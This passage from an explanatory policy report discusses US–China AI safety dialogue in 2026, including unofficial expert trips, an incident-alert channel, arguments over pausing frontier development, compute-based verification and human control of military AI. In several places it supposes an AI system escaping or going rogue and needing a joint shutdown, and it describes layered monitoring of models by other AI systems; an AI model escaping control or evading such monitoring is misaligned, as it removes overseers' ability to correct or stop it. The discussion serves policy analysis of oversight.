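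Other groups have concentrated on loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April, shortly before the Trump–Xi summit. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who had worked on the National Security Council staff, presented a method of watching for early signs of loss of control, adapted from how intelligence agencies look for signs of an attack. Karson Elmgren explained how layers of monitoring, some run by other AI systems, could keep track of models too complex for people to supervise alone. Mark Beall, who had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. They came back convinced there was a basis for structured talks.

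They went to argue for such talks, so their optimism is not surprising. People who agree to meet foreign experts are also more likely than their colleagues to favour cooperation. It is hard to show that any unofficial meeting changed a government's mind. Despite the work on terminology, the two governments gave their dialogue different names in September.

The meetings could still be useful in a crisis. If American logs showed strange behaviour by a Chinese model, a researcher in Washington who had spent years talking to a colleague in Beijing might learn within an hour whether the behaviour was a known fault. But Chinese experts would need permission to answer, and might not get it in an emergency. Sun treats unofficial meetings as a supplement to official talks. He would begin with less sensitive matters, since nuclear weapons are too secret for either side to reveal much.

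In November, experts were still discussing how to make the September agreement work. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a public discussion for 23 November on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel.

### Whether either country would pause

Some people want the two countries to go further and slow the development of the most powerful AI before any system escapes. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "pace" the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but neither began a formal pause on its own. Anthropic wanted a mechanism that was lawful, verifiable and coordinated across the industry.

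Bessent rejected the idea on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Two weeks later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, just before his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Within hours, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that they disagreed again in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

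Bessent's argument is sound if it is about the United States pausing alone. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If they stop for a year and Chinese companies don't, the Americans end up four months behind. If both stop, the Americans restart with the same lead, unless Chinese companies use the time to catch up in other ways, for instance by making better chips. A prediction that China won't stop while the United States keeps going is little evidence of what China would do if both had to stop. Chinese officials could make the same prediction about Americans, and Trump's statements would support it.

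Some evidence suggests that China might have less to give up than Bessent assumed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They warn that an American attempt to win such a race could fail, start a war, or produce a superintelligence that people cannot control. Lu Chuanying, a professor in Shanghai and another of the Tsinghua contributors, adds that China's strategic documents do not use the term "artificial general intelligence" and that China concentrates on using AI throughout its economy. However, government plans are an imperfect guide to what companies do, and China's best models in 2026 were not far behind the American ones.

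The claim that companies cannot slow down is also weaker than it was. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council in September that the company had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again. OpenAI could reverse a decision about its own work whenever it liked, but a pause between rivals would have to last even when one of them saw an advantage in ending it.

An agreement between the United States and China would need verification, but Rendall and colleagues consider existing measurements of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking computing power instead. They cite as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear tests. Inspectors in a data centre would still have to distinguish forbidden training from ordinary use of the same chips.

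The two governments would also need a limit they could both accept. An equal limit near China's present level would take away most of the United States' advantage. A freeze at present levels would leave China with about a seventh of American capacity, and Beijing would probably see that as another form of chip control. Because of the American lead, many people in Washington see a pause as unnecessary, and many in Beijing see it as unfair.

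Even the promise about military AI would be difficult to check. Qi observes that armed forces are building AI into many parts of their intelligence gathering and decision-making, so requiring a human to give the final order solves only part of the problem. An officer might approve a strike in three seconds because a computer recommended it. The United States could say that a human had been involved, but China could not tell whether the officer had weighed the decision or just accepted the recommendation.

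In some ways, a joint shutdown of a rogue AI would require less of the two countries than a pause, because it would be temporary and have a definite target, and neither would have to give up its ambitions. Trump's dislike of global regulation need not rule it out, since his treasury secretary proposed the incident alerts in the same week as the "globalist scheme" speech. But a leader who had spent years telling the public that slowing down means losing would have to switch off some of the country's best data centres, perhaps for several hours before anyone could confirm that the rival had done the same.
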